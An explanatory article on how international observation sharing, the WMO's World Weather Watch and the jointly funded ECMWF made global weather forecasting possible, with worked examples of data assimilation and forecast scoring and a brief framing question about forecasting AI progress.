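# International data sharing and pooled institutions in weather forecasting, and whether forecasts of AI progress could have the same

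## Why a weather forecast needs observations from the whole world

Modern weather forecasting relies on numerical weather prediction, in which a computer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and uses the laws of physics to calculate how that state will change. Ten designated centres do this for the whole globe. Nine are national, in Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The tenth is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which its member states fund jointly. Rea (2025) explains in *WMO Systems for Global and National Benefit* that forecasts everywhere else, including those in phone weather apps, build on the output of these centres.

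The centres depend on observations from nearly every country. Governments exchange these through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency with 193 members. *Pioneering the Collection and Exchange of Meteorological Data* (Branski, 2010) describes the WMO's World Weather Watch, which the members approved in 1963, as a single system that joins national observing, telecommunication and forecasting facilities. The reasons for sharing on this scale are partly physical and partly economic.

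### From observation to forecast

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by determining the current state of the atmosphere and then calculating how it would change. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a full set of equations and a procedure for solving them, but the arithmetic took far too long by hand to produce a useful forecast. Electronic computers slowly removed that obstacle, though computed forecasts did not consistently beat human forecasters until the 1970s, according to *WMO Data Exchange* (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, 2021). Forecasting today has three steps.

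The first step is to observe the atmosphere. At midnight Greenwich time, an observer at Giles, in central Australia, releases a balloon that measures temperature, humidity and wind to a height of more than 20 kilometres. Rea notes that staff at over a thousand other sites launch balloons at the same moment. Ground stations, ships, drifting buoys, aircraft and satellites add more measurements. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes some 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments. Other observations are still needed. SOFF (2021), a United Nations fund for weather stations in poor countries, points out that no satellite measures air pressure at the surface and that balloons give vertical detail that satellites miss.

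The second step is to make the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Observations alone are not enough, because they contain errors and leave large gaps. Forecasters therefore start with a short forecast from a few hours earlier and correct it with the new measurements, which is called data assimilation. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives the example of a noon analysis that starts from a six-hour forecast. The Met Office, the British weather service, compares the correction to a pair of scales on which the more certain source carries more weight. Suppose the short forecast for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the best compromise weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. The forecast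 then gets four times the weight of the thermometer, so the analysis is 10.4°C.

A real system makes this adjustment for the whole globe at once and keeps the result consistent with physical laws. The short forecast also carries older information forward because, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject explains, it is based on the previous analysis and therefore on previous observations. A balloon reading taken over land yesterday can thus improve today's estimate for a stretch of ocean where nobody has measured anything.

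In the third step, the computer moves the analysis forward in time. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, and the equations give the rate at which each value is changing. The computer uses these rates to calculate the values a few minutes later, then recalculates the rates from the new values and repeats. If each round covers ten minutes, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 rounds. The weather in a box depends only on its near surroundings over one round, but over many rounds it depends on a growing area that eventually covers most of the planet.

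### How far away the relevant air lies

The travelling lows that bring much of the wind and rain to the middle latitudes give a feel for the distances. A fact sheet from the Government of Canada describes a typical one as 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres wide, with a life of three to ten days and a generally eastward track at 30 to 50 kilometres an hour. The upper speed comes to 1,200 kilometres a day. For a forecast for London, and a low that travels due east, the starting points are these:

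| Days ahead | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h | Where the faster low is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 km | 1,200 km | The Atlantic, about 500 km west of Ireland |
| 3 | 2,160 km | 3,600 km | Near Newfoundland |
| 7 | 5,040 km | 8,400 km | British Columbia, in western Canada |

British stations and a few ships might detect the low-pressure system that will reach Britain tomorrow. The one due in three days is still on the far side of the Atlantic, and the one due in a week is a third of the way round the world, measured along London's latitude.

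The forecast depends on an even larger area than this suggests. Many lows live for less than a week, so the one that will hit London in seven days may not exist yet, and the model has to produce it from the larger flow in which it will form. That flow moves faster than the lows do. In lecture notes, Yu, of the University of California, Irvine, gives the rule that surface lows move at about half the speed of the wind at the 500-millibar level, some five and a half kilometres up. Air at that height would travel 16,800 kilometres in a week, two thirds of the way round the world at London's latitude. Small errors also grow and spread as the calculation proceeds, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, so a gap in the analysis anywhere eventually degrades the forecast everywhere.

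Large weather patterns stay predictable for longer than small ones. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* puts the current limit for a good forecast at about two days for fronts, four for lows, and eight for the long planetary waves that set the character of a week's weather. Forecasters can therefore predict only the largest patterns a week ahead, and no single country's stations could capture those.

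Estimates differ on how far ahead a forecast can look before it needs observations from the whole world. Riishojgaard and colleagues say that observations from a country's own territory are enough for a few hours or perhaps a day, and that data from everywhere else become necessary beyond a few days. Rea puts the threshold at a day or two. SOFF, a fund that was then raising money for stations abroad, gives the shortest figure, 24 to 36 hours. Brookings' *It’s critical that we invest in better global weather and climate observations* says three to four days, and adds that missing observations in the Pacific islands could harm forecasts for Europe seven to ten days ahead. There is no sharp cutoff, because the influence of distant air rises steadily, so the answer depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

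A country still depends on observations from other countries even if it models only its own territory. Many weather services run limited-area models, which represent local hills and coasts in finer detail. But air crosses the edges of such a model throughout the forecast, and the values at those edges typically come from a global model. SOFF compares the local model to a magnifying glass, which cannot correct errors in the picture beneath it.

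### How forecasters score their work

Verification is the routine scoring of forecasts against what happened. A simple count of correct forecasts is a poor measure of ability, because anyone who predicts a dry day in the Sahara will nearly always be right. Forecasters therefore distinguish accuracy from forecast skill, which CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian-hosted guide, defines as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. The reference requires no expertise, such as chance, a repeat of today's weather, or the average for the season.

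The most widely quoted score for large-scale forecasts is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is a departure from the seasonal average, and the score is the correlation between the forecast anomalies and the observed ones across a map. If $f_i$ is the forecast value at place $i$, $o_i$ the observed value and $c_i$ the average for that place and time of year, the anomalies are $f'_i = f_i - c_i$ and $o'_i = o_i - c_i$. The formula, as *WeatherBench 2* applies it at each forecast time, is

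$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f'_i\, o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\, f_i'^2 \;\sum_i w_i\, o_i'^2}}$$

where the weight $w_i$ allows for the fact that grid boxes shrink towards the poles. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a common test for weather models, then averages the result over many forecasts. The score runs from 1 for a perfect match of pattern to −1 for a perfect mirror image, and a forecast that merely repeats the seasonal average gets zero.

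Take four towns with equal weights:

| Town | Seasonal average | Forecast | Observed | Forecast anomaly | Observed anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25°C | 28°C | 27°C | +3 | +2 |
| B | 15°C | 14°C | 13°C | −1 | −2 |
| C | 5°C | 7°C | 8°C | +2 | +3 |
| D | −5°C | −7°C | −4°C | −2 | +1 |

The products of the paired anomalies are 6, 2, 6 and −2, which add up to 12. The squared anomalies add up to 18 for both the forecast and the observations, so the score is 12 / √(18 × 18), or 0.67. The forecast had the right sign in every town except the fourth.

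Subtracting the average is the most important step here because a forecaster deserves no credit for knowing that town A is always warmer than town D. Without that step, the correlation between the forecast and observed temperatures is 0.998, but forecasting just the seasonal averages would have scored 0.986. ECMWF (2015) likewise explains that the average is subtracted because seasonal variations can make raw correlations misleadingly high.

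ECMWF's rule of thumb is that a forecast places highs and lows too poorly to be useful once its score drops below 0.6. The centre's main single forecast typically drops below 0.6 around day eight or nine. The average of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, typically does so around day ten. The useful range of both has grown over the decades.

The score measures pattern but not size, so it would still be 0.67 if every forecast anomaly in the table were half as large. Forecasters therefore also report the typical size of the error, in degrees or other units. Some versions of the formula differ slightly. In its operational scoring, ECMWF first subtracts the mean over the whole area from each set of anomalies, which would lower the score here from 0.67 to 0.65.

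Forecasters also need shared observations to score their forecasts, because they usually compare each forecast with a later analysis made from those observations. Where stations are few, as in much of the tropics, forecasters have trouble even finding out how good their forecasts were.

Scoring forecasts also requires a reliable record of past weather to supply the seasonal averages. Old analyses make a poor record because every upgrade of the forecasting system leaves an artificial jump in the series. Scientists therefore create a consistent record, called a reanalysis, by running one modern system over decades of archived observations. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, goes back to 1940 and covers the globe at a resolution of about 30 kilometres, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026).

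### Observations as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. *Funding meteorological services* (Freebairn and Zillman, 2002) finds that basic weather infrastructure and general forecasts have both properties, and therefore favours government funding and free provision. Observations fully meet the first condition, since data from the Giles balloon are worth no less to forecasters in Tokyo after forecasters in Washington have used them. A country that contributes its own readings gets everyone else's in return, and those cost far more than it could pay alone. Rea estimates that the world's weather infrastructure costs roughly $10 billion a year.

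Each country can save money on its own stations and still receive observations from the others. Suppose a balloon station costs $1 million a year and improves forecasts enough to provide $3 million a year in benefits, spread evenly over 100 countries. The world has a net gain of $2 million a year, but the country that pays for the station gets back only $30,000. If that country considers only its own budget, it will close the station, and if all 100 do the same, they will all end up worse off.

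Something close to this happened in 2015, when Russia cut its balloon launches from two a day to one. SOFF cites an ECMWF study in which forecasts got worse across the whole Northern Hemisphere, while only Russia saved money. The United States, by contrast, has long paid for balloon stations in the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and the Caribbean because its own forecasts benefit. In the first half of 2018, a balloon sounding over French Polynesia improved global forecasts about 9 to 50 times as much as one over France, depending on the island. The places where another station would help most are therefore often small and far from the people who would benefit.

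A country's own stations matter most for its own forecasts over the next few hours, so every government has some selfish reason to maintain them. Observations, unlike a broadcast forecast, are also easy to withhold, because a weather service can refuse to send its data abroad or charge for them. This makes observations an impure public good, but it also gives the members of an exchange something to bargain with and makes the rules of the exchange important.

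WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* presents a report in which Daniel Kull of the World Bank and co-authors estimate that better surface observations would bring more than $5 billion a year in benefits. This figure is a projection made partly by organisations that campaign for the spending, but it leaves out any lives saved.

### Two meanings of "AI forecasting"

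The phrase "AI forecasting" can refer to two unrelated activities. Machine-learned weather forecasting predicts the weather with a model trained on past weather data instead of one that solves physical equations. Most such models were trained on ERA5, so they too depend on the shared observations. AI progress forecasting predicts what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects.

The comparison with weather concerns this second activity. Weather forecasters share measurements of the present and a consistent record of the past, and they routinely score their predictions by agreed methods. Do people who forecast AI progress lack these things, and if so, could the organisations that publish AI trends or the government institutes that test AI systems supply them?

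## From the first agreements to the World Weather Watch, 1853 to 1979

The first international agreement on weather data covered observations made at sea. In August 1853 twelve delegates from ten countries met in Brussels at the urging of Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US Navy lieutenant who compiled charts of winds and currents from ships' logs. The charts made voyages faster and safer, and more logs would improve them if every crew recorded the same things in the same way. The delegates agreed on a code for observing and a standard register. A history on Google Arts & Culture describes the agreement as probably the first international data sharing agreement.

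Maury left out land stations. An article on Dickens Journals Online, written the following year, attributes this to the Royal Society in London, which supported common rules for ships but expected resistance to them on land. The writer thought Europe's scientists would readily have agreed to such rules. According to *Congress Mania in Brussels*, the new Belgian state, which hosted the meeting, developed such conferences to strengthen its soft power.

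The telegraph soon made an agreement on land observations necessary. Meteorologists could now map observations taken at the same moment over a large area, watch a storm move and warn the people in its path. By the 1860s Paris was the hub of a European exchange of observations, but countries took readings at different hours and in different units. In 1873 the heads of the weather services met in Vienna and began to set up the International Meteorological Organization (IMO), which formally came into being in Rome in 1879. Its first president, the Dutch meteorologist Christophorus Buys Ballot, called for a worldwide network, free exchange and common methods, as WMO's *19th Century Origins* recounts. He also proposed an international fund for observatories on islands and in other remote places. The proposal failed, and such places still have too few stations.

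### Why an association of directors became an agency of governments

The IMO's founders decided in 1879 that it would work better as a non-governmental body. The directors of the national weather services met as scientists and could not commit their governments. Each service was free to ignore the standards they agreed on. The organisation had no permanent secretariat until 1926 and never had more than $20,000 a year to spend, according to *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006).

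One project shows how little the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) could do. In 1905 the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed a worldwide weather network linked by telegraph. The IMO reduced his proposal to a collection of monthly and annual averages from about 500 land stations, two for each ten-degree square of latitude and longitude. Most of the data came by post, in a variety of formats. The volume for 1911 appeared in 1917, later volumes were up to thirteen years late, and the series ended with the data for 1932.

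Many directors nevertheless opposed official status because they feared that politicians would take over their meetings. Others argued that only governments could guarantee a permanent exchange, and aviation strengthened their case. In 1919 governments signed a convention on air navigation that included rules for exchanging weather data several times a day. They created their own commission to apply those rules and ignored the technical commission that the IMO had just formed on the same subject. The IMO was losing control of its standards while radio and teletype were carrying more data than ever. Weather services used so many codes that a 1945 handbook did not survey them.

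In 1929 the IMO wrote to governments to ask for official status, and most of them ignored the letter. In 1935 it tried a less direct approach, sending its invitations to governments and asking them to appoint their weather directors as official representatives. Members had drafted a convention by 1939, but the war delayed it. They opened the World Meteorological Convention for signature in Washington on 11 October 1947. Edwards counts 31 signatories, while UIA's *International Meteorological Organization (IMO)* gives 42. The convention came into force in March 1950, and a year later the WMO became a United Nations agency.

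Governments gave the new body little power to compel them. Members promised to "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions, but any member could refuse by notifying the secretary-general and giving reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, kept observing every two hours when most members thought every three was enough. In 1955 the members separated the practices necessary for a minimal global data set, which everyone was expected to follow, from others that were desirable. Departures from both remained common for years.

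Joining the United Nations also limited full membership to states that the UN recognised as sovereign, which shut out the People's Republic of China and divided countries such as Germany. China shared no weather data before 1956. But the organisation now had some money, and its annual budget rose from about $300,000 in the early 1950s to nearly $4 million in 1968. It also had direct access to the General Assembly, which proved valuable once satellites arrived.

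### What the satellites changed

The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint study of the Earth by scientists from dozens of countries, was a trial run for a global weather network. About 2,100 surface stations and 650 upper-air stations took part, including three chains that ran from pole to pole. Copies of all the data went to centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and Geneva. But the centres only compiled what national services sent them, and the full set was not ready until 1961. In 1959 some delegates proposed making the Geneva centre permanent, but most members preferred to let each country publish its own data.

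Forecasters, meanwhile, needed global data within hours. By the end of the 1950s, about ten countries were running computer forecasts or planning to. Gaps in the observations harmed these forecasts far more than they had harmed hand-drawn ones. The largest gaps were over the oceans, where ships and a few islands could never provide full coverage.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In April 1960 the United States launched TIROS-1, the first satellite built to observe the weather. A camera in orbit could photograph clouds over any ocean, but it also passed over other countries. Only these two governments could launch one, so every other country would depend on them for the pictures. The two governments still needed other countries' balloons and ground stations, because pictures of clouds could not replace the measurements taken by those instruments.

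In September 1961 President Kennedy told the UN General Assembly that the United States would propose joint efforts in weather prediction and eventually in weather control. In December the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1721, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), which asked the WMO to report on how countries could use the new space technology to advance atmospheric science and improve forecasts, and on how to organise and pay for the work.

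The WMO gave the job to Harry Wexler of the United States and Viktor Bugaev of the Soviet Union, who finished by June 1962. They proposed a World Weather Watch in which a few centres would process observations for all weather services. They also called for more observations, faster communications, and training for countries that lacked trained staff. According to the WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50* (2013), Bugaev's stated aim was that "any country could receive meteorological information on any scale". The WMO credits Wexler with the name, but Rasmussen, in *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, traces it to a planning report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

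The UN General Assembly welcomed the report in December 1962. In Resolution 1802 (*Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee*, 1962), it asked the WMO for a more detailed plan, with emphasis on satellites and training. It also invited the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, to develop an accompanying research programme. The WMO's members approved the concept in April 1963 and spent four years on the details. In 1967 they adopted a first plan, for 1968 to 1971.

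### Why rivals cooperated

The planning began in the months around the building of the Berlin Wall and continued through the Cuban missile crisis. Historians and participants have offered several explanations for why the two sides worked together.

The simplest explanation is that both superpowers gained. In Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism* (2023), Edwards compares weather data to the post, which serves everyone better if it can cross borders. John Zillman, a former WMO president, recalls in the same article that the superpowers were looking for a way to cooperate that was in everybody's interest. The best evidence is that Cuba and the United States kept up their routine exchange of weather data during the missile crisis. Yet mutual benefit was not always enough, since nearly all exchange had stopped in both world wars. The US military kept its own observing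 network partly in case this happened again.

Military planners also wanted global data. Jet aircraft and missiles flew through high-altitude winds that few stations measured, and the path of nuclear fallout depended on the wind. In the 1950s the US Air Force's weather service had an average of 11,500 staff, more than any other weather agency in the world. About half of US government spending on weather research in that decade went to research on controlling the weather, possibly as a weapon.

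Spy satellites provided another motive. Every state controlled its own airspace, but no law set its upper limit, so a government might have objected to foreign cameras passing overhead. Edwards cites the historian Walter McDougall, who argues that Kennedy's proposals were covertly meant to head off such objections, since countries that received weather pictures every day would be less inclined to complain about photographs of their missile silos. Resolution 1721 fits this reading, because its first part declares outer space free for all states to use. The Soviet Union wanted spy satellites too and never raised the issue. Callahan (2014), in *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War*, adds that TIROS itself came out of a national security project, which NASA officials then presented as an instrument of international science.

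Other writers emphasise American influence. Andrew Blum, who wrote a history of weather forecasting, tells Eos that the World Weather Watch was about "creating a new scientific world according to American terms". The United States made the opening proposal and gave the most aid, but a Soviet scientist helped to write the plan, Moscow became one of its main centres, and Soviet aid was typically about half the American amount. The historian Joshua Howe points instead to the roughly forty countries that became independent after 1955. The United Nations had to show that it was useful to them, and help with a weather service was one way to do so. This explains the training programmes better than it explains the exchange between Washington and Moscow.

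These explanations mostly account for different facts. Mutual benefit explains the daily exchange, which began long before the satellites and survived the worst crisis of the period. The politics of space explains the timing, and why a president and the General Assembly suddenly took an interest in meteorology. Countries may also have had little to lose by sharing information that rivals could work out anyway. The Soviet Union withheld the locations of some stations near its northern borders, but American analysts worked out where they probably were by checking which positions best fitted several months of weather maps.

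Politics still intruded at times. At the WMO's congress in 1971, a Cuban delegate denounced the exclusion of socialist countries and the American war in Vietnam, and the US representative answered in kind.

### Three systems on three levels

The World Weather Watch's observing, telecommunication and data-processing systems each work at three levels:

| Level | Observing | Telecommunication | Data processing |
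|---|---|---|---|
| World | Satellites, and standards for all stations | A main network that joins the world centres and regional hubs | World centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, which produce large-scale analyses and forecasts |
| Regional | Station networks that neighbouring countries plan together | Six regional networks | Regional centres, which add detail for their part of the world |
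| National | Land stations, balloons, ships and aircraft | Lines from each station to the national centre | National centres, which issue forecasts and warnings to the public |

The observing system began with what countries already had. Branski reports that in the mid-1960s about 8,000 land stations and 4,000 ships made standard surface observations. Only a tenth of the land stations and a few of the ships also measured the air above them. About 3,000 aircraft also provided readings, and polar-orbiting satellites took pictures of clouds.

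Satellites also determined where the first world centres would be. Only a few places could process the data, and a WMO text in NATO's *Activities of International Organizations Concerned with Meteorology* explains that Moscow and Washington were the obvious choices because they would have the data from their own spacecraft. Melbourne later filled the need for a centre in the Southern Hemisphere. Other countries could also get pictures without waiting for processed data. From the end of 1963 an American satellite broadcast them directly to the ground as it passed, and any weather service could receive them with equipment that cost less than $50,000. Stations in France, India and Australia soon did.

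The telecommunication system uses hubs because direct lines between all countries would be impractical. Connecting 100 weather services directly to one another would take 4,950 lines. If 15 of them act as hubs and each of the other 85 connects to one hub, the network needs at most 190 lines, including those between hubs. Moscow and Washington opened a direct line for sending weather charts in the summer of 1964. Callahan calls this "Cold Line" the political basis of the World Weather Watch, although the members had approved the concept a year earlier.

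A failure at one hub can cut off every country connected through it. Early equipment stored each message before passing it on, and staff did part of the work by hand. Rasmussen notes that outages were a particular problem at the regional level.

### The journey of one balloon sounding

Suppose a weather station in South-East Asia launches a balloon at midnight Greenwich time. The balloon carries a small instrument package called a radiosonde, which sends its readings down by radio as it rises. Staff track the balloon by radar and work out the wind at each height from its drift. They convert the results into a standard code that a computer or forecaster in any country can read.

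The station sends this message to its national centre, which passes it to a regional hub, in this example Bangkok. Tokyo collects the observations from Bangkok's zone, according to a routing table from the network's later years in WMO's *Responsibilities of Centres on the Main Telecommunication Network*. Tokyo then puts the message on the main network, which carries it to Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.

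In Washington, the sounding becomes part of the analysis from which a computer calculates the weather for the following days. In the system's first years, the forecasts did not cover the whole planet. Riishojgaard and colleagues date the first routine global computer forecasts to 18 September 1974, when the United States began producing them from the shared observations and its own satellite data.

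The forecast then goes back along the same network. A regional centre may refine it with a more detailed model or local data. Forecasters at the national centre adjust it using their knowledge of local hills and coasts, then issue it to the public. So the country that launched the balloon receives a forecast based on its own reading and those of nearly every other country, without having to run a global model.

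### Who owns it and who pays

Member countries own and operate the facilities, according to WMO's *World Weather Watch*, and the programme itself owns almost none of this equipment. Each government pays for the stations on its territory and any centre it hosts, and satellite operators pay for their satellites. Neighbouring countries arrange the lines between them, as long as they meet their obligations to the wider network. The American contribution appeared in the federal budget, and the White House (1971) sent Congress an annual report on federal agencies' plans for the coming year.

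The WMO's own spending went mainly on meetings, publications and planning. Its secretariat did no research and ran no data networks. This arrangement let countries join without giving up control of their weather services and start with the equipment they had. It also meant that nobody had a duty to fill gaps in observations over poor countries or the open ocean.

Aid was supposed to help with that. In 1963 the members approved a development fund of $1.5 million for the four years from 1964, to pay for equipment and communications that existing UN programmes could not cover. The WMO also ran a voluntary assistance programme, which Edwards dates to 1956. For every $10 the United States gave, the Soviet Union typically gave about $5, nearly all in equipment and services, and Britain and France gave about $1 each. By 1972 the WMO and UN development programmes together had spent about $55 million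 on weather services in developing countries. They had sent some 700 expert missions and paid for 1,500 fellowships.

The aid also spread common standards that the WMO could not impose. Donated instruments followed its specifications, and newly trained meteorologists learned its codes and procedures. But balloon stations need a constant supply of expensive equipment, and Rasmussen concludes that this cost prevented members from ever completing the planned upper-air network.

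### The 1979 Global Weather Experiment

After resolution 1802, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions each set up a committee on atmospheric research. By 1967 the two efforts had merged into the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, under a joint committee of twelve scientists. The WMO could then concentrate on the daily network, while scientists from universities, academies and government laboratories designed the experiments. The committee told the WMO what observations the research needed and recommended new techniques for routine use.

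A first large field campaign took place over the tropical Atlantic in 1974 to find out how small tropical weather systems affect the atmosphere's larger-scale circulation.

The Global Weather Experiment of 1979 was much more ambitious. The planners of the 1960s had imagined observations covering the whole planet, and the regular network still fell well short. The organisers strengthened it with extra stations on land and on ships, and then added equipment for the places it missed:

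| Equipment | What it added |
|---|---|
| Five satellites in geostationary orbit, each fixed above one point on the equator | Winds, calculated from the movement of clouds |
| Four satellites in polar orbit | Temperatures at different heights |
| Long-lived balloons at high altitude | Readings from around the tropics |
| Drifting buoys | Readings from the Southern Ocean |
| Specially equipped airliners | Readings along their routes |
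| Reconnaissance aircraft | Soundings from instruments dropped through the air |
| Research ships | Detailed wind profiles in the tropics |

A satellite system called Argos located the balloons and buoys and relayed their readings, so no ship had to collect them. Other scientists timed their studies of the monsoons in Asia and West Africa for the same period. They could use the global data, and their measurements added detail to it over those regions.

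The Geophysical Year had left no permanent global network. But by 1979 the World Weather Watch had the communication lines and processing centres to make use of new instruments, and many of those tested in the experiment went into daily use. Forecasts for Australia and New Zealand, which lie downwind of large stretches of ocean, improved sharply at about the same time.

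## ECMWF as a shared research and operations centre, from 1971

The World Weather Watch linked facilities that individual countries owned. In the 1970s a group of European governments went further and jointly paid for one centre, with its own computer and scientists, to forecast the weather four to ten days ahead. Useful forecasts then reached only two or three days, as Woods, secretary to the centre's council, explains in *Medium-Range Weather Prediction* (2006).

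### The case for a joint centre

The idea came from governments rather than meteorologists. In October 1967 ministers of the European Communities' then six members asked a working group to look for ways to cooperate in six fields, including meteorology. They feared that no European country could keep up technologically on its own. ECMWF's *Meteorology is international* reports that a proposal for a "European Meteorological Computing Centre" followed within months. The planners soon invited countries outside the Communities to join.

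A study group under Heinz Reiser of Germany delivered a design in August 1971. The group also had to show that the centre would pay for itself. Little research existed on the value of longer forecasts, so it held 156 interviews in 15 countries with people in farming, construction, energy, transport and other trades that depend on the weather. From these it estimated a gain of 200 million units of account a year, against a running cost of 7.5 million (about £87 million and £3.3 million at the January 1972 exchange rate). The group put the ratio of benefit to cost at about 25 to 1, though an ECMWF anniversary article gives 20 to 1.

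The estimate assumed that a six-day forecast would be about as good as the best two-day forecasts of the time, which was optimistic. ECMWF's *Forty years of advancing global numerical weather prediction* puts the range of skilful forecasts at three days in 1975 and nearly seven in 2015. But even a twentieth of the estimated benefit would have covered the running cost.

National weather services also lacked the means to do the work separately, according to the French government's bill to ratify the treaty (Sénat, *Projet de loi autorisant la ratification de la Convention*, 1975). The government expected the centre to have a staff of about 140 and an annual budget of £5.04 million from 1978.

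### How many countries founded it

Ministers approved the project in November 1971, and negotiators spent almost two years on the treaty, known as the Convention. Several countries offered sites. The British one, near Reading, won partly because it was close to the Met Office and a university. According to Woods, the last serious dispute was about the official languages.

Sources disagree on how many countries signed. A Luxembourg parliamentary paper from the Chambre des Députés (2025) says that 17 did so in 1973, and ECMWF's *History* refers to 18 founding states. The Dutch government's treaty database has the date of each signature and ratification, in Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing the European Centre for medium-range weather forecasts*. Together with the treaty's own list of the countries that drafted it, these dates give the following count:

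| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Helped to draft the Convention | 19 |
| Signed on 11 October 1973 | 15 |
| Signed in all, with Austria in January 1974 | 16 |
| Had ratified by 1 November 1975 | 13 |
| Were bound by it on that day | 12 |
| Were members by September 1977 | 17 |

The number 17 therefore matches the count of early members but not the count of signatures. The figure of 18 could come from the French bill, which lists the nine countries that by then belonged to the Communities and nine others. It omits Norway, which had helped with the drafting but joined only in 1989.

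The Convention could take effect only when two-thirds of the signatories, including the host country, had ratified it and those states accounted for at least 80 per cent of the planned contributions. Eleven countries had ratified by late August 1975, but they accounted for only 60 per cent of contributions. Germany's ratification on 29 September raised the total to 81 per cent, and the Convention came into force on 1 November.

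### Contributions and votes

The English text of the Convention appears in a Serbian ratification law, Otvoreni parlament's *Zakon o potvrđivanju Originalne konvencije 1975 o osnivanju Evropskog centra* (2014). It bases each country's contribution on its average gross national product over the latest three years with statistics. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$C_i = B \times \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

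where $C_i$ is the contribution of country $i$, $B$ the amount that members must raise and $Y_i$ the country's average product. The Council, in which all members sit, updates the scale every three years and can temporarily reduce the share of a country in special circumstances, such as a low income per person. Since 2010 the rule has used gross national income instead.

The treaty's authors attached a provisional scale, which they used only to decide when the Convention would take effect. Applied to the budget that France expected for 1978, it gives a sense of the sums involved:

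| Country | Share | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 21.12% | £1,064,000 |
| France | 19.75% | £995,000 |
| United Kingdom | 16.66% | £840,000 |
| Italy | 11.75% | £592,000 |
| Ireland | 0.50% | £25,000 |
| Luxembourg | 0.12% | £6,000 |

Ireland would have paid £25,000 a year for the same forecasts as Germany. Germany would have paid over forty times as much, but still only about a fifth of the centre's cost.

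Each state has one vote in the Council, but a budget passes only if two-thirds of the states vote for it and those states pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. On the provisional scale, the four largest contributors provide 69 per cent of the money but would need the votes of nine more of the 19 countries. The other fifteen could not pass a budget alone because they contribute only 31 per cent. France and Germany could block a budget together, and so could any seven small countries. A few decisions, such as admitting a new member, require a unanimous vote.

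A country that objects to the cost cannot stop paying as easily as it could stop launching balloons. Once the Council adopts a budget, every member owes its share, and one that falls too far behind loses its vote. No member could give notice to leave in the first five years. A member that leaves must keep paying for at least two more years, loses its claim on the centre's property and must compensate the other members for certain losses.

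Under the Convention, the centre closes if departures raise the remaining members' contributions by a fifth, unless the Council votes to carry on. When a country with share $s$ leaves, the others must pay $1/(1-s)$ times as much as before, so a single departure is enough to trigger closure if the country pays at least a sixth of the total. On the provisional scale, Germany and France each pay that much, while the United Kingdom, at 16.66 per cent, falls just short.

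In return for their contributions, members receive forecasts and can also use the centre's forecasting software for free, send staff for advanced training and run their own research on its computer. The Convention lets the Council set members' share of computing time, which ECMWF's *Who we are* gives as 25 per cent. For most of the centre's history, outsiders had to buy much of the forecast data that members received by right.

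Other rules protect the staff from national pressure. The director and officials may not take instructions from any government, and no country can reserve a post for its own nationals. The Council appoints twelve scientists to advise on the research programme, as individuals rather than as national delegates.

### From twelve days to five hours

The first director, the Danish meteorologist Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, started work in January 1974, nearly two years before the centre legally existed. He set August 1979 as the date for the first regular forecasts. To avoid spending a decade developing a new model first, he asked for existing models from two American groups, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. Both agreed, on condition that the centre send a scientist to work with them for a few months and learn how the software worked.

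The staff began on a hired computer, a CDC 6600, in temporary offices near the Met Office. The machine was good enough for developing a model but far too slow for forecasting. ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* calculates that a ten-day forecast would have taken twelve days. The centre also bought time on the Met Office's IBM computer, so at least one member had a powerful machine of its own.

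The Cray-1, a new supercomputer, made the plan practical. The centre began with the first one built, which had been at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, and installed its own at Reading in 1978. A ten-day forecast took about five hours on the Cray-1, nearly sixty times faster than on the CDC 6600.

On 1 August 1979 the Met Office copied the day's observations onto magnetic tape, and someone drove the tape to Reading. The computer failed that evening. Staff restarted it with a different version of its operating system, and ECMWF's first operational forecast went out four hours late (ECMWF, 2019). The model used grid boxes 210 kilometres wide, in 15 layers, and kept sea surface temperature constant throughout the forecast.

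The centre calculated forecasts for ten days ahead but sent its members only the first seven days. Some early forecasts were remarkably good for the whole ten days, while others were of little use after less than a week. Most members' weather services received their early charts by post. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 1* (1980) reports that the first medium-speed link to one of these services, in Sweden, became fully operational in December 1979. The centre ran forecasts five days a week until August 1980 and daily after that.

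### How a change reaches the daily forecast

The centre has always been both a research institute and a forecasting service. Its scientists can therefore test ideas on the system that produces the daily forecasts, and they soon learn if the forecasts go wrong.

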